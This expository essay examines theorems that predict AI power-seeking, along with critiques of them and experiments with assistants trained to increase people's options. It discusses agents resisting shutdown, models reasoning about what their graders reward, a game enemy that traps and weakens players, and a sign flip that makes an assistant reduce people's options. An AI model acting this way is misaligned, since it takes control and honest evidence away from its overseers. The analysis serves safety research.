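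To support the warning, a procedure must also have settings that steer outcomes rather than actions. In the opening scene of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari adventure game, the player has five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the other four were fatal. A procedure retargetable over actions would then choose a fatal one for most of its settings. A procedure retargetable over outcomes would climb down for most settings, because staying alive leads to many more outcomes.

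Turner and Tadepalli also use this game to connect retargetability with skill. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never leaves the first room under any of the rewards they consider, so changing between those rewards can't redirect it to other rooms. They compare it with an algorithm that can explore three more rooms and receives a fixed reward for each item it holds at the end. The first room contains a key, and a later room contains a sword. If this second agent stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping the two values makes it leave to get the sword.

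They speculate from such cases that better training methods will be more retargetable, since a method that is useful for many tasks has to produce different behaviour for different tasks. This is plausible, but their theorem requires much more than the ability to do many things. They also name cases in which the result doesn't apply or is no cause for concern, including an agent whose aims match people's interests and one that is retargetable only over actions.

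### Shuffled rewards and trained agents

A share of an orbit is not a probability, because designers don't choose reward functions uniformly at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be more likely to arise than others.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) develops this into the most thorough critique of the theorems. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values describes a robber, but does not show that the person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the share of permutations that favor crime without making the person any more likely to commit one. Likewise, an agent may accept shutdown because of its training rather than by luck, even if it would resist under most permutations of its values.

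Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how the designer sets up the environment. The example replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of linked states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If that were a sound prediction about real agents, adding a Dreamland would be an easy way to make them harmless. One could reply that a sensible agent would treat all the Dreamland states as much the same, but then counting states is no longer a guide to behaviour, and the prediction about shutdown relied on that count. Splitting "be in room one" into two goals distorted goal-attainment power in the same way.

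Thorstad's objection succeeds against anyone who reads "eight-ninths of the orbit" as "an eight-ninths chance", but the older argument about shutdown doesn't depend on that fraction. If a robot is rewarded only for fetching a book from room seven, the task itself gives it a reason to stay on until it has the book. Ordinary tasks give an agent no reason to accept shutdown, so designers must supply one. Turner and colleagues add that even designers who try to specify a good reward may find it hard to avoid harmful power-seeking.

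Tarsney defends the worry by asking whether anyone can be very sure, before deploying a capable agent, that training has removed a default tendency to seek power. The exact share hardly matters by that standard, and Tarsney remarks that even a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

Thorstad is more optimistic about training, partly because language models understand moral reasons. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o answered that it would not. One answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what an agent would do if it had the means and a strong incentive.

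### Options as a built-in drive

So far, the agent has pursued options only as a means to its reward. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that power-seeking can also come directly from a drive for empowerment. They start from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and plans for the highest expected reward. AIXI needs unlimited computing power. Self-AIXI approximates it by learning to predict its own actions instead of searching every possible plan.

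Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty for the gap between Self-AIXI's current mix of policies, ζ, and the optimal policy, π\*. They then rearrange the formula for *variational empowerment*, an estimate of empowerment that can never exceed the true value, into

variational empowerment = empowerment − gap between π\* and ζ

The gap is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and is never negative. As the agent learns, ζ approaches π\* and the gap shrinks to zero, so the left-hand side rises. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that an ideally intelligent agent maximises empowerment.

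The derivation shows only that the *estimate* of empowerment becomes accurate when the gap closes. Empowerment itself may not change. A robot locked in a room with only one possible action will soon learn the optimal policy, so its gap will be zero, but its empowerment will also be zero. The formula maximises over ways of estimating empowerment, which does not move the robot towards a place with more options.

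An earlier step is also doubtful, because Hayashi and Takahashi equate the probability of an action given what happened afterwards with the optimal policy's probability for that action given what came before. If the agent follows that policy, the two probabilities can be equal over a single step only when the outcome carries no information about the action, and in that case empowerment is zero.

The remaining claim is conditional. If an agent receives a bonus for its own empowerment, it will prefer a region with more options even when both regions give the same reward. This is true by construction, and the agents that Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005 already fit the description. It still matters for safety, because a harmless goal would not remove such a drive. Hayashi and Takahashi give the example of an AI scientist that pursues truth purely out of curiosity. Their paper contains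 no experiments, and it doesn't establish that capable agents acquire this drive unless someone builds it in.

### Whether one agent's gain is another's loss

The theorems about POWER concern a single agent, so they cannot show that anyone else loses options. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies for agents that care about the distant future tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents, but they write that they do not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. They cite game experiments in which an agent that minimises a player's empowerment behaves as an adversary, but in those experiments the player's loss is the agent's objective, not a by-product of the agent's own gain.

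Options are not always scarce, as in the earlier example of the corridor with every door open. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each would accept any topping another suggested. They all have absolute power over the pizza at once. Gallow likewise sees no reason to assume that an AI's power and humanity's are zero-sum, if power means being able to pursue one's own ends effectively.

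Tarsney thinks that power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. If the robot can guarantee that room five stays locked, the person can't have the power to open it. The off switch is the clearest case, since the person can't turn the robot off whenever they like if the robot can make sure it stays on. If the robot's best policy is to prevent a shutdown that the person wants, the robot gains power by taking away the person's power to turn it off.

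A person who can no longer switch the robot off has lost one option, though an important one. How much more the person loses depends on what the robot must do to protect itself. It might guard the switch, lock the person in a room, or be so useful that nobody wants to turn it off. Thorstad therefore separates the claim that agents will pursue power from the much stronger claim that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Many people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks control of the world. Thorstad also discusses Gallow's point that getting rid of people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

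Bostrom's example of an agent that calculates the digits of pi supplies the missing premise, but it relies on assumptions that the theorems don't contain: the agent's goal has no natural stopping point, the resources it wants are finite, and nothing in its goal gives weight to people. A conflict follows easily from these assumptions. It becomes severe if the agent has near-absolute power, because people can then do little to prevent outcomes they oppose. The third premise is therefore reasonable for a very capable agent whose aims clash with people's, but unsupported as a general claim about agents that keep their options open.

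### Evidence from trained models

Observations of recent models offer some evidence about what agents learn in training, which the theorems do not cover. OpenAI describes "metagaming" late in reinforcement learning, where models reason so elaborately about the test itself that researchers struggle to tell whether a model thinks it is in training. A model may also recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that following instructions is always what gets rewarded. When a model acts on what it thinks its graders reward, its behaviour is a poor guide to its goals. These observations do not test the theorems, which concern the share of permuted reward functions that favour keeping options open in a fixed environment. A relevant experiment would train many agents in the same environment, with the rewards shuffled between them, and count how many avoid shutdown or keep their options open.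 Reasoning about a test also differs from pursuing options, since a model can guess what its graders want without gaining any new ability to act.

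## Why raising a person's options is thought beneficial

The case for an empowering assistant is that people's goals are hard to infer and change over time, while having more options helps with most goals. If both premises hold, an assistant can help people without finding out what they want.

Myers and colleagues support the first premise by pointing out that people act against their goals, don't always know what those goals are, and revise them. Much research on machine assistance uses the *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine pursue the same reward but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to infer it from the person's behaviour. Du and colleagues note that this approach fails when people behave differently from the machine's model of them, or when the true goal isn't among those the machine considers. The machine could ask the person, but Ellis, Myers and colleagues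 (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, object that questions interrupt people and can make the help feel like a burden.

The second premise applies the instrumental convergence thesis to people. If money, health and options help an AI agent achieve almost any goal, they should do the same for a person.

A robot can compute a person's empowerment without knowing their goals, but it must recognise the person, know which actions they can take, and predict what those actions would do. Proponents argue that these things are easier to learn than what the person wants, and that getting them wrong does less damage.

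### A replacement for Asimov's laws

Asimov's three laws require a robot to protect people first, obey them second, and preserve itself third. Salge and Polani expect most people to agree with the sentiment, but they doubt that a robot could apply the laws, since even courts argue about what counts as harm. They also think an emergency stop is too crude, because switching off a robot in the middle of a vital task can hurt someone.

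They replace each law with a channel capacity:

- *Human empowerment* runs from the person's actions to the person's senses, and stands in for the First Law.
- *Human-to-robot transfer empowerment* runs from the person's actions to the robot's sensors, and stands in for the Second.
- *Robot empowerment* runs from the robot's actions to its own sensors, and stands in for the Third.

In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's way but can't hurt the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. It is low when the robot stands right next to the person and gets in the way. A robot that maximises human empowerment would therefore block the laser without being told that lasers are dangerous or that the person wants to pass, but only when the person is close enough to the beam to benefit.

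An AI that aims to raise a person's empowerment needs no separate rule to protect them from death, since a dead person has no empowerment. This objective also discourages overprotection, because locking someone in a padded room would lower their empowerment. In the World Economic Forum article, Salge says that people don't want to be "oppressively protected by robots to minimize any chance of harm".

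Human empowerment gives a robot no reason to stay nearby when its position makes no difference to the person. Transfer empowerment does, because it rewards the robot for staying where the person can influence it. It also rewards reliable responses. If the robot always moves the same way when the person waves, the person can learn to steer it by waving, which gives them a crude command language. Salge and Polani prefer rewarding the person's influence on the robot to rewarding the robot's influence on the person, because control over a shared variable, such as the robot's position, is limited. A robot rewarded for influencing the person would have a reason to take that control away.

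The third measure brings the robot's own options back into the objective. In another simulation, a safety mechanism turns the robot off when it comes too close to a person. The robot's empowerment falls to zero in a circle around the person, so a robot that maximised only this measure would keep its distance. Asimov's ranking would settle such a conflict, but a weighted sum of three measures has no ranking. Salge and Polani describe a computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game that used such a sum. When enemies threatened both the companion and the player, the companion saved itself first, because the player had more health left, and then rescued the player. That may have been the right order for that fight, but it depended on the numbers, not on a rule that the player comes first.

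Salge and Polani consider their proposal best suited to preventing a robot from obstructing people in the short term, and they do not offer their measures as a complete ethics. They also warn that the robot's judgment depends on how far ahead it looks. A robot that looks only a few seconds ahead can stop a bullet but would count an environmental law as a pure loss of freedom.

### Instrumental convergence as a reason for hope

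Omohundro and Bostrom treated instrumental convergence as a cause for alarm, but Jacob Cannell, in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), calls it good news for AI safety. He argues that if nearly all long-term goals call for the same means, an AI can give people those means without a detailed model of human values.

A person can care how their life goes in fifty years without a firm idea of what they will want by then. Health, knowledge, money and allies will probably help them get it, whatever it is. A plan that maximises their options over those decades will therefore look much like one that maximises their unknown future utility. Cannell expects the two plans to become more alike as the planning horizon gets longer.

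Cannell also uses this argument to answer a standard objection based on Goodhart's law, which holds that a stand-in for a goal stops tracking the goal once someone optimises the stand-in hard. Most stand-ins have this weakness, but Cannell argues that empowerment is robust by construction because it directly estimates the path on which good plans for most goals converge.

The argument takes the form of four claims, at least one of which Cannell says must be true:

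1. Instrumental convergence is false in realistic environments.
2. Approximations of empowerment are no use for building general AI.
3. General AI will not learn models of itself and others.
4. An altruistic AI differs from a selfish one only in whose empowerment it maximises.

Cannell finds the first three implausible and accepts the fourth, which amounts to changing the subscript in O_i(s). Most technical objections to an AI that empowers people therefore also apply to an AI that empowers itself. Anyone who thinks an AI that empowers itself is feasible enough to fear should think an AI that empowers people is feasible too.

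Changing the subscript is harder than the fourth claim implies. An AI has privileged access to its own actions and knows fairly clearly which system it is, but it must work out who counts as a person and what would empower them. In a comment on the post, Steven Byrnes doubts that an AI would have a robust concept of empowerment to apply. Byrnes asks how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible, and has no answer.

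Byrnes also takes up another commenter's objection that an AI maximising a person's options would want that person to gather resources and never spend them. Cannell agrees that a long-term view favours saving. One remedy is to give the AI a discount rate closer to the person's own, but this weakens the convergence, which depends on looking far ahead. Another is to use learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term, which still requires the AI to know some of the person's values.

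The doubts about the warning that AI will seek power also apply to the case for raising a person's options. Tarsney's proof that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will prefer is equally a problem for an assistant that doesn't know the person's goals. If one chute helps people who want to avoid a room and another helps people who want to reach one, no measure of options ranks the two chutes correctly for both groups.

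The warning about AI power-seeking also needs less instrumental convergence than the proposal to have AI empower people does. Worry is justified if there is a fair chance that a capable agent's goals favour gaining power, and Tarsney thought a 50% chance was more than enough. For an assistant that people rely on, giving a person more options has to serve that person's goals nearly every time. If Gallow and Thorstad are right that instrumental convergence is weaker than its supporters think, that weakens the warning somewhat and removes much of the support for the proposal.

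Cannell concedes that, because of convergence, people could not at first tell an altruistic AI from a selfish one by what it said or did. An altruistic AI would also begin by seeking power for itself, because power would help it to help people, so its early plans would look very similar to those of a selfish AI. Cannell suggests studying the AIs' internal workings and testing them in simulated worlds, where their plans might diverge sooner.

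Cannell cites experiments by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques as early evidence for the approach. In them, one program, the assistant, helped another by increasing the number of states its partner could reach. The assistant opened a door for its partner and, if it planned far enough ahead, stepped aside so that the partner could reach a reward at the end of a tunnel. When it planned less far ahead, it blocked the tunnel to keep its partner out of a place with few options. In a game of tag, assistants that protected their partner's choices did better than assistants trained directly on the partner's success. Cannell thinks this was because a measure of choice gives feedback more often than a rare win or loss does.

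### A guarantee about the average person

Cannell's argument is informal. Myers and colleagues prove a theorem connecting a person's effective empowerment to the reward that person collects, and believe it is the first formal link between the two. They assume that the person's reward function R comes from a distribution 𝓡, which can describe either uncertainty about one person or a population with varied goals. The person chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × the action's value), so a higher β means fewer mistakes. 𝓙 is the person's expected reward, averaged over 𝓡 and over starting states and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their Theorem 3.1 concerns discount rates γ close enough to 1:

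√𝓔 ≤ (β/e) × 𝓙, or equivalently 𝓙 ≥ (e/β) × √𝓔

𝓔 is effective empowerment, measured in natural-log units (1 bit is about 0.69 of these units), and e is about 2.72. If β is 2, an assistant that gives the person an 𝓔 of 0.2 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.61, while an 𝓔 of 0.05 guarantees at least 0.30.

The proof relies on how much people's actions reveal about their goals. Over a very long horizon, a single action has no lasting effect, so it carries information about the distant future only by revealing what the person is trying to achieve. If all actions are worth about the same to someone, they will choose almost at random and reveal very little. So if a person's actions carry information, some must be worth noticeably more to them than others, which sets a lower bound on the average reward.

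The theorem gives only a lower bound on reward, so it doesn't show which of two assistants is better. In the example above, the second assistant might deliver an average reward of 0.9 and the first only 0.65, and both would satisfy the theorem. An assistant that maximises 𝓔 raises the guaranteed minimum, but it may pass up a policy that would serve people better.

The theorem depends on two assumptions. The first, which Myers and colleagues call *skill coverage*, is that rewards are distributed as if each person divided a fixed amount among all the states at random, with every division equally likely. Few of these people care mainly about one thing. With eight states, only one person in sixteen puts more than half of their reward on a single state, and with a hundred states practically nobody does. The average therefore gives almost no weight to a person who badly wants one particular thing.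 Myers and colleagues say the argument also works for some other distributions, but in general needs a correction for states that many people want.

The second assumption, *ergodicity*, requires that the person can eventually reach every state. The proof uses a strong form of it, in which the distant future doesn't depend on where the person is now or what they do next. Absorbing states, which can't be left once entered, rule this out. One example is a person with a β of 2, who chooses almost at random, in the version of the corridor with eight open doors and rooms that nobody can leave. Effective empowerment, 𝓔, is 3 bits, or 2.08 in the theorem's units. But since 𝓙 can't exceed 1, the theorem would limit 𝓔 to (2/e)², or 0.54, so it fails in this corridor. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee where a mistake is permanent, including when nobody can switch a robot back on.

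Even where both assumptions hold, a lower bound on the average doesn't guarantee any particular person a good outcome. Suppose eight equally likely people each want a different room and receive a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. A robot that opens seven doors and keeps the eighth locked forever achieves an average reward of 0.875, well above the guarantees in the example, while the person who wants the eighth room gets nothing. A designer who cares about the whole population may be satisfied with that average, but a real assistant may be serving the person who gets nothing, or anyone else whose goal is unusual.

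### Helping without knowing the goal

Researchers have also directly tested assistants designed to empower people. Two of the experiments described here involved real people. Du and colleagues studied 20 players of a landing game, and Ellis and colleagues studied 18 programmers. All the other experiments used programs in place of people.

Du and colleagues first compared empowerment with goal inference in a grid where a simulated person headed straight for a goal, but heavy blocks stood in the way. The assistant could move the blocks and could see everything except the goal. The person started either in a corner closed off by two blocks or in the centre with a block on each of the four sides. They ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps. They left failed trials out of the average number of steps.

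| Assistant | Success from corner | Steps | Success from centre | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 4.10 | 100% | 1.91 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.80 |
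| Maximises the variance of final states | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant was wrong or unsure about the goal and put a block on top of it. The person then waited beside the block, so the assistant learned nothing more and both stayed stuck. An assistant that maximised empowerment kept no list of goals and always freed the person, but from the centre it took nearly twice as many steps as inference with a short, correct list. Du and colleagues conclude that inference is better when the list is short and correct. They also suggest combining the methods, because switching to empowerment would have moved the block in the failed trials.

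The set-up favours empowerment, since a trapped person benefits from release whatever their goal is. Du and colleagues chose these cases because help matters most in them, but the trials provide little evidence about a person who is already free and needs help with one specific thing. The rival method was also weak. It failed half the time, and an assistant that accounts for its uncertainty about the goal might have done better, since it should avoid dropping a block on any likely candidate.

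In their study with people, Du and colleagues used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot shared the controls and could override the player. It wasn't given the location of the flags, but it received the player's last 20 actions. Each of the 20 participants practised alone for 25 rounds and then played 50 rounds with each of two copilots, without knowing how they differed. Both copilots were trained with a reward for landing in the right place. One also received a small bonus for the variance of the lander's final position over ten simulated flights with random controls, the same easily computed substitute for empowerment as in the last row of the table.

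Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus copilot and 17% of the time with the other, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They also agreed more strongly that the bonus copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They reported more control as well (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was no longer statistically significant once Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. Some players said the copilot steadied the craft but reduced their control over moving left and right.

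The landing study is good evidence that giving a copilot a bonus for raising the player's options can make shared controls easier to use. It is weaker evidence that a copilot can help without knowing the player's goal, because the training reward already included landing at the flags, and the bonus had a weight of only 0.001. With a much larger weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

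Before the study, Du and colleagues had tested the copilots with simulated pilots. The bonus helped most with a pilot that took the wrong action 30% of the time, raising its success rate from 8.5% to 30.7%. A steadier craft evidently gives an erratic pilot more time to recover. The bonus made almost no difference for a pilot that tended to repeat its last action (38.4% without it and 37.3% with it).

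### Cooking with a simulated partner

Myers and colleagues trained assistants to raise effective empowerment in the block-moving grid. In the harder versions, the variance substitute failed and assistants that inferred the goal or the reward struggled. The assistant trained on effective empowerment did better, though with two blocks it learned more slowly than the substitute. Looking ahead mattered, since a version that took the most empowering action at each step and ignored later steps did far worse.

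Myers and colleagues then used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The simulated person was a program trained to imitate recorded play, and the assistant carried ingredients and dishes. They rewarded the assistant only for effective empowerment but judged it by the game's score.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Variance substitute | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
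| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. It did this because it gave the partner's choice of pot more effect on what happened next.

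Random moves are the most informative comparison because they did at least as well as the variance substitute everywhere and beat reward inference by a wide margin in the Cramped Room. The empowering assistant scored 21% to 40% higher than random moves, a real gain given that it had no access to the score. But Myers and colleagues didn't include an assistant trained on the score, so the table doesn't show how much more the empowering assistant could have helped. They acknowledge that real people may behave differently from their simulated partners.

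### Writing only what the programmer would have written anyway

Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix a wrong assumption in the middle of it. The remedy is to train an assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

The method cuts a finished program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely the text after the cut is. It keeps the longest stretch of that text whose total probability stays above 2^(−η), where η is a threshold the designers choose, and trains the assistant to produce exactly that stretch. With η = 0.32, the whole stretch must be at least 80% likely. With η = 4, it need only be about 6% likely, so a stretch of ten tokens (short pieces of text) qualifies if each token is 76% likely given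 the ones before it.

Entropy connects the method to effective empowerment, because the information that the programmer's next token carries about the future can't exceed the uncertainty about that token. If anyone could guess the token, typing it gives the programmer almost no influence, so an assistant may as well type it. But a token can be hard to guess and still make no difference, such as the name of a temporary variable, and the assistant will stop there too. The method assumes that people have more influence once someone has dealt with the routine text, but it doesn't measure how many options the programmer has after a suggestion.

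In the simulated tests, one language model played the programmer and another the assistant on 554 competitive programming problems. The programmer could accept or reject each suggestion before adding up to ten tokens of its own. With Google's Gemma 3 27B as the programmer, the pair solved 17% to 18% of the problems when the assistant was trained in this way, depending on the model behind the assistant, and 7% to 10% with the best alternative assistants. With Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the programmer, the relative gains were smaller: 22% against 20%, 25% against 17%, and 28% against 17%.

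The 2025 abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reports an average improvement of 192% over an assistant trained on ordinary snippets, which would mean 2.9 times as many problems solved. In the results, only the assistant built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comes close to that ratio. With the other two assistants, the simulated programmer solved at most about twice as many. The later abstract, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, omits the figure and keeps the main results with people.

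Those results come from 18 programmers. Each spent 25 minutes on one of two Python problems without help, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in an order that neither they nor the researchers could see. One assistant used the new method with η = 4. The other was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Ellis and colleagues report that:

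- 78% of participants, or 14 of the 18, said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more.
- 61% found its suggestions more relevant, a result that could easily be due to chance.
- Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% for the other assistant.
- They later deleted an average of 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion, compared with 12.9.

The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person and the other made about 333, so participants accepted fewer suggestions in total from the trained assistant, roughly 17 compared with 21. Its suggestions were also about half as long. People evidently liked an assistant that interrupted less and wrote less, but the study can't separate the benefit of stopping at a decision from the benefit of being brief. Ellis and colleagues don't report whether participants finished more of the problem with either assistant.

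This assistant predicts what the programmer will write without inferring a goal, and its suggestions help only if the predictions are right. It is therefore goal-agnostic in a weaker sense than a robot that unlocks every door.

Ellis and colleagues warn that someone could train an assistant to empower itself rather than a person, which would produce a general power-seeking agent. They say their own methods don't pose this risk because they focus on collaboration with people. The assistant they tested is harmless in this respect, but a simpler explanation is that it learned to copy stretches of finished programs and never planned ahead to maximise anyone's options. It therefore had no occasion to gather resources or protect itself.

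## What changes when the options belong to someone else

Ellis and colleagues' warning, that someone could train an assistant to empower itself, points to how close the two objectives are. Both are settings of one formula:

U(s) = w_R × O_R(s) + w_H × O_H(s)

O_R(s) measures the robot's options in state s, and O_H(s) measures the person's. The designer picks the weights w_R and w_H, and the robot receives U as its reward at every step. A designer who also wants a task done can add an ordinary reward, as Du and colleagues did for their landing copilot.

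The table shows scores for the four states of the corridor under different pairs of weights, based on the number of rooms each agent could enter within two steps. The first weight in each pair is for the robot's own options.

| State of the corridor | Power-seeker (1, 0) | Empowering assistant (0, 1) | Even mixture (½, ½) | Adversary (½, −½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six doors locked, robot has the key | 8 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
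| All doors unlocked, robot has the key | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Six doors locked, person has the key | 2 | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| Six doors locked, robot off with the key inside it | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The adversary would rather be off than let the person have the key. The empowering assistant has no preference between opening the doors and handing over the key, so even a tiny weight on its own options decides its choice. With a weight of 0.01 on its own options and 1 on the person's, opening the doors scores 8.08 and handing over the key scores 8.02, so the assistant keeps the key. A tiny negative weight on its own options would make it hand the key over.

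### A companion and an adversary from the same policy

Researchers have built mixtures of this kind for video games. In *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton designed a computer-controlled companion that helps a player through a dungeon. The companion maximises *coupled empowerment*, a weighted sum of its own empowerment, the player's empowerment, and a transfer term for how much the companion's actions could affect what the player later senses. After some experimenting, they chose weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

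If the player's empowerment has any positive weight, the companion shoots an enemy that threatens the player, even if that enemy is no danger to the companion. The transfer term keeps the companion near the player. A companion that maximised only its own empowerment would stay in the middle of a room, because a narrow passage allows few moves. With a transfer weight of at least 0.3, the companion follows the player through the passage. When enemies threaten both of them, the companion saves itself first if the player can survive a hit, but sacrifices itself if the player has only one health point left. Guckelsberger and colleagues suggest that a strict ranking could replace the weights, with the player's empowerment at the top and the companion's own at the bottom.

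*New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) turns the same policy into an enemy by giving the player's empowerment a negative weight. By default, the enemy's own empowerment has a weight of 0.5, the player's −0.5 and the transfer term 0.1. If the enemy can push, it shoves the player into lava and blocks the way back. If it can also heal, it waits until the player is nearly dead, then heals them just enough to keep them alive but too weak to escape. It keeps the player alive because having a player to control adds to its own empowerment. With a lower weight on its own empowerment, the enemy lets the player die.

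The healing enemy complicates Gallow's point that an agent may lose options by getting rid of people, because an agent might keep people around to preserve its own options and still leave them helpless. Both game studies are demonstrations, though. The researchers designed each scene to bring out a behaviour and described what happened. They used no human players and didn't measure how often the behaviour occurs.

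Reversing the sign of the assistant's reward would train it to reduce a person's effective empowerment instead of increasing it. Myers and colleagues, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, call this change "trivial" and imagine someone using the result to handicap political opponents. The networks that estimate empowerment would stay the same, and only the reward would change. A good model of what gives people options is therefore equally useful for taking those options away, and a safe objective does not protect people from someone who can edit the assistant's weights.

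### Fixed supply, separate lives and shared gains

How much the weights matter depends on how the robot's options and the person's are connected.

Suppose that each of the eight rooms has its own key, that nobody can copy a key, and that only its holder can enter the room. The robot starts with all eight. Each agent can also stay in the corridor, so holding k keys gives k + 1 options, and every key the robot hands over moves one option from its side to the person's. If O simply counts options, the robot gives everything to whichever side has the larger weight. If O is in bits, a robot that gives away k keys scores

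w_H × log₂(k + 1) + w_R × log₂(9 − k)

It divides the ten options roughly in proportion to the weights when they are positive. Without the transfer term, the companion's weights of 0.5 and 0.2 would give the person six keys and leave the robot two. The same weights can therefore produce a compromise or a total handover, depending on the measure.

An empowering assistant gives away all eight keys whichever measure it uses. A power-seeker keeps them all, and so does a robot whose only objective is to reduce the person's options. When supply is fixed, an observer therefore can't distinguish self-interest from hostility from the robot's behavior.

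Stavrianos, in a project that Alex Turner mentored, studied games in which the players' rewards always add up to the same constant. A player's power is the best reward they could expect given how the others actually play, averaged over the player's possible goals. Stavrianos proves that the players' powers add up to at least that constant, and equal it only at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy.

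For example, suppose the robot and the person each show heads or tails. The robot gets 1 if the coins match, the person gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. If both always show heads, the robot has a power of 1 because it is already winning. The person also has a power of 1, because switching to tails would win every time. Their powers add up to 2, although only one can win any round. If both choose at random, each has a power of ½ and the total falls to 1. Power becomes scarcer as players stop making mistakes that others could exploit, which supports the worry about very capable agents, at least where goals are directly opposed. A robot assistant that maximised the person's power could also do so in an odd way, by always showing heads.

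At the other extreme, the robot and the person live in separate buildings and neither can affect the other. Here the power-seeker and the adversary can do no harm, and the empowering assistant ranks all its actions equally. If the designer has given the assistant's own options even a slight positive weight, that weight now determines everything it does. The game companion avoids this indifference because the transfer term draws it back to where it can affect the player. But the enemy has a positive transfer weight too, so an agent that stays close to someone might be there to help or to harm.

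The same action can also increase both agents' options. Suppose the corridor has two open rooms and the robot can collect up to three tools, each of which opens two more rooms for both agents. With m tools, each agent has 2 + 2m rooms. Any weights with a positive sum make the robot collect all three tools, so a power-seeker, an empowering assistant and an even mixture behave identically. The adversary with weights of ½ and −½ scores zero whatever it does. Watching a robot gather tools in this corridor therefore reveals very little about whose options it values.

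An AI that increases a person's power may increase its own even more. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a robot that does research and tells a person what it finds. Some findings may make sense only to the robot, which then gains more power than the person it is trying to help. They consider it debatable whether this is a problem if people's power rises as well. An assistant whose objective gives no weight to its own options would ignore the widening gap unless it expected the gap to reduce the person's options later.

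### Whether the power-seeking theorems cover the assistant

A robot that collects tools for someone else's sake still seeks power, because the measure of its own options rises. Turner and colleagues' theorems don't show how common this would be, because they describe agents with ordinary rewards, for which both weights in the formula are zero. The power-seeker in the formula has the built-in drive for its own options that Hayashi and Takahashi describe, so no theorem is needed to show that it seeks power. An empowering assistant maximises the *person's* options, and whether it also seeks power for itself remains an open question.

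The theorems apply to most reward functions in an orbit, but the assistant has only one of them, which can be an exception. Suppose the assistant is the robot from the earlier example, which must end up permanently in one of eight rooms or switched off. It gets in the way, so the person has three options if it is in any of the rooms and four if it is off. The assistant's reward is the person's number of options, so it gets 4 for being off and 3 for being in any room. Moving the 4 to each of the nine final states in turn gives an orbit of nine reward functions. Staying on is optimal under eight of them, as the theorem implies, but the assistant has the ninth and switches itself off.

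When Turner and colleagues say that their results apply to individual reward functions, they mean the orbit of each one, so the results do not imply that every reward function favours power-seeking.

The assistant's reward is high where the person has many options, so it is also not a random draw from its orbit. Most shuffled versions of it would not measure anyone's options. This structure could make the assistant more inclined to seek power than a typical reward in the orbit would, as with the tools, or less inclined, as when it gets in the person's way.

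Another difficulty is that the theorems require a fixed reward for each state. A policy's value is then the sum of each state's reward multiplied by the discounted time the policy spends there. The counting argument depends on the fact that swapping the rewards of two states doesn't change how long a given policy spends in them.

Effective empowerment breaks this separation because it depends on what the robot does next. The corridor with eight open doors can be worth 3 bits, but it is worth 0 if the robot locks whichever door the person approaches, so that state has no single reward to swap. Goal-attainment power also depends on what the robot does next. Heitzig and Potham compare it to *performative reinforcement learning*, in which an agent's policy changes the rewards it receives.

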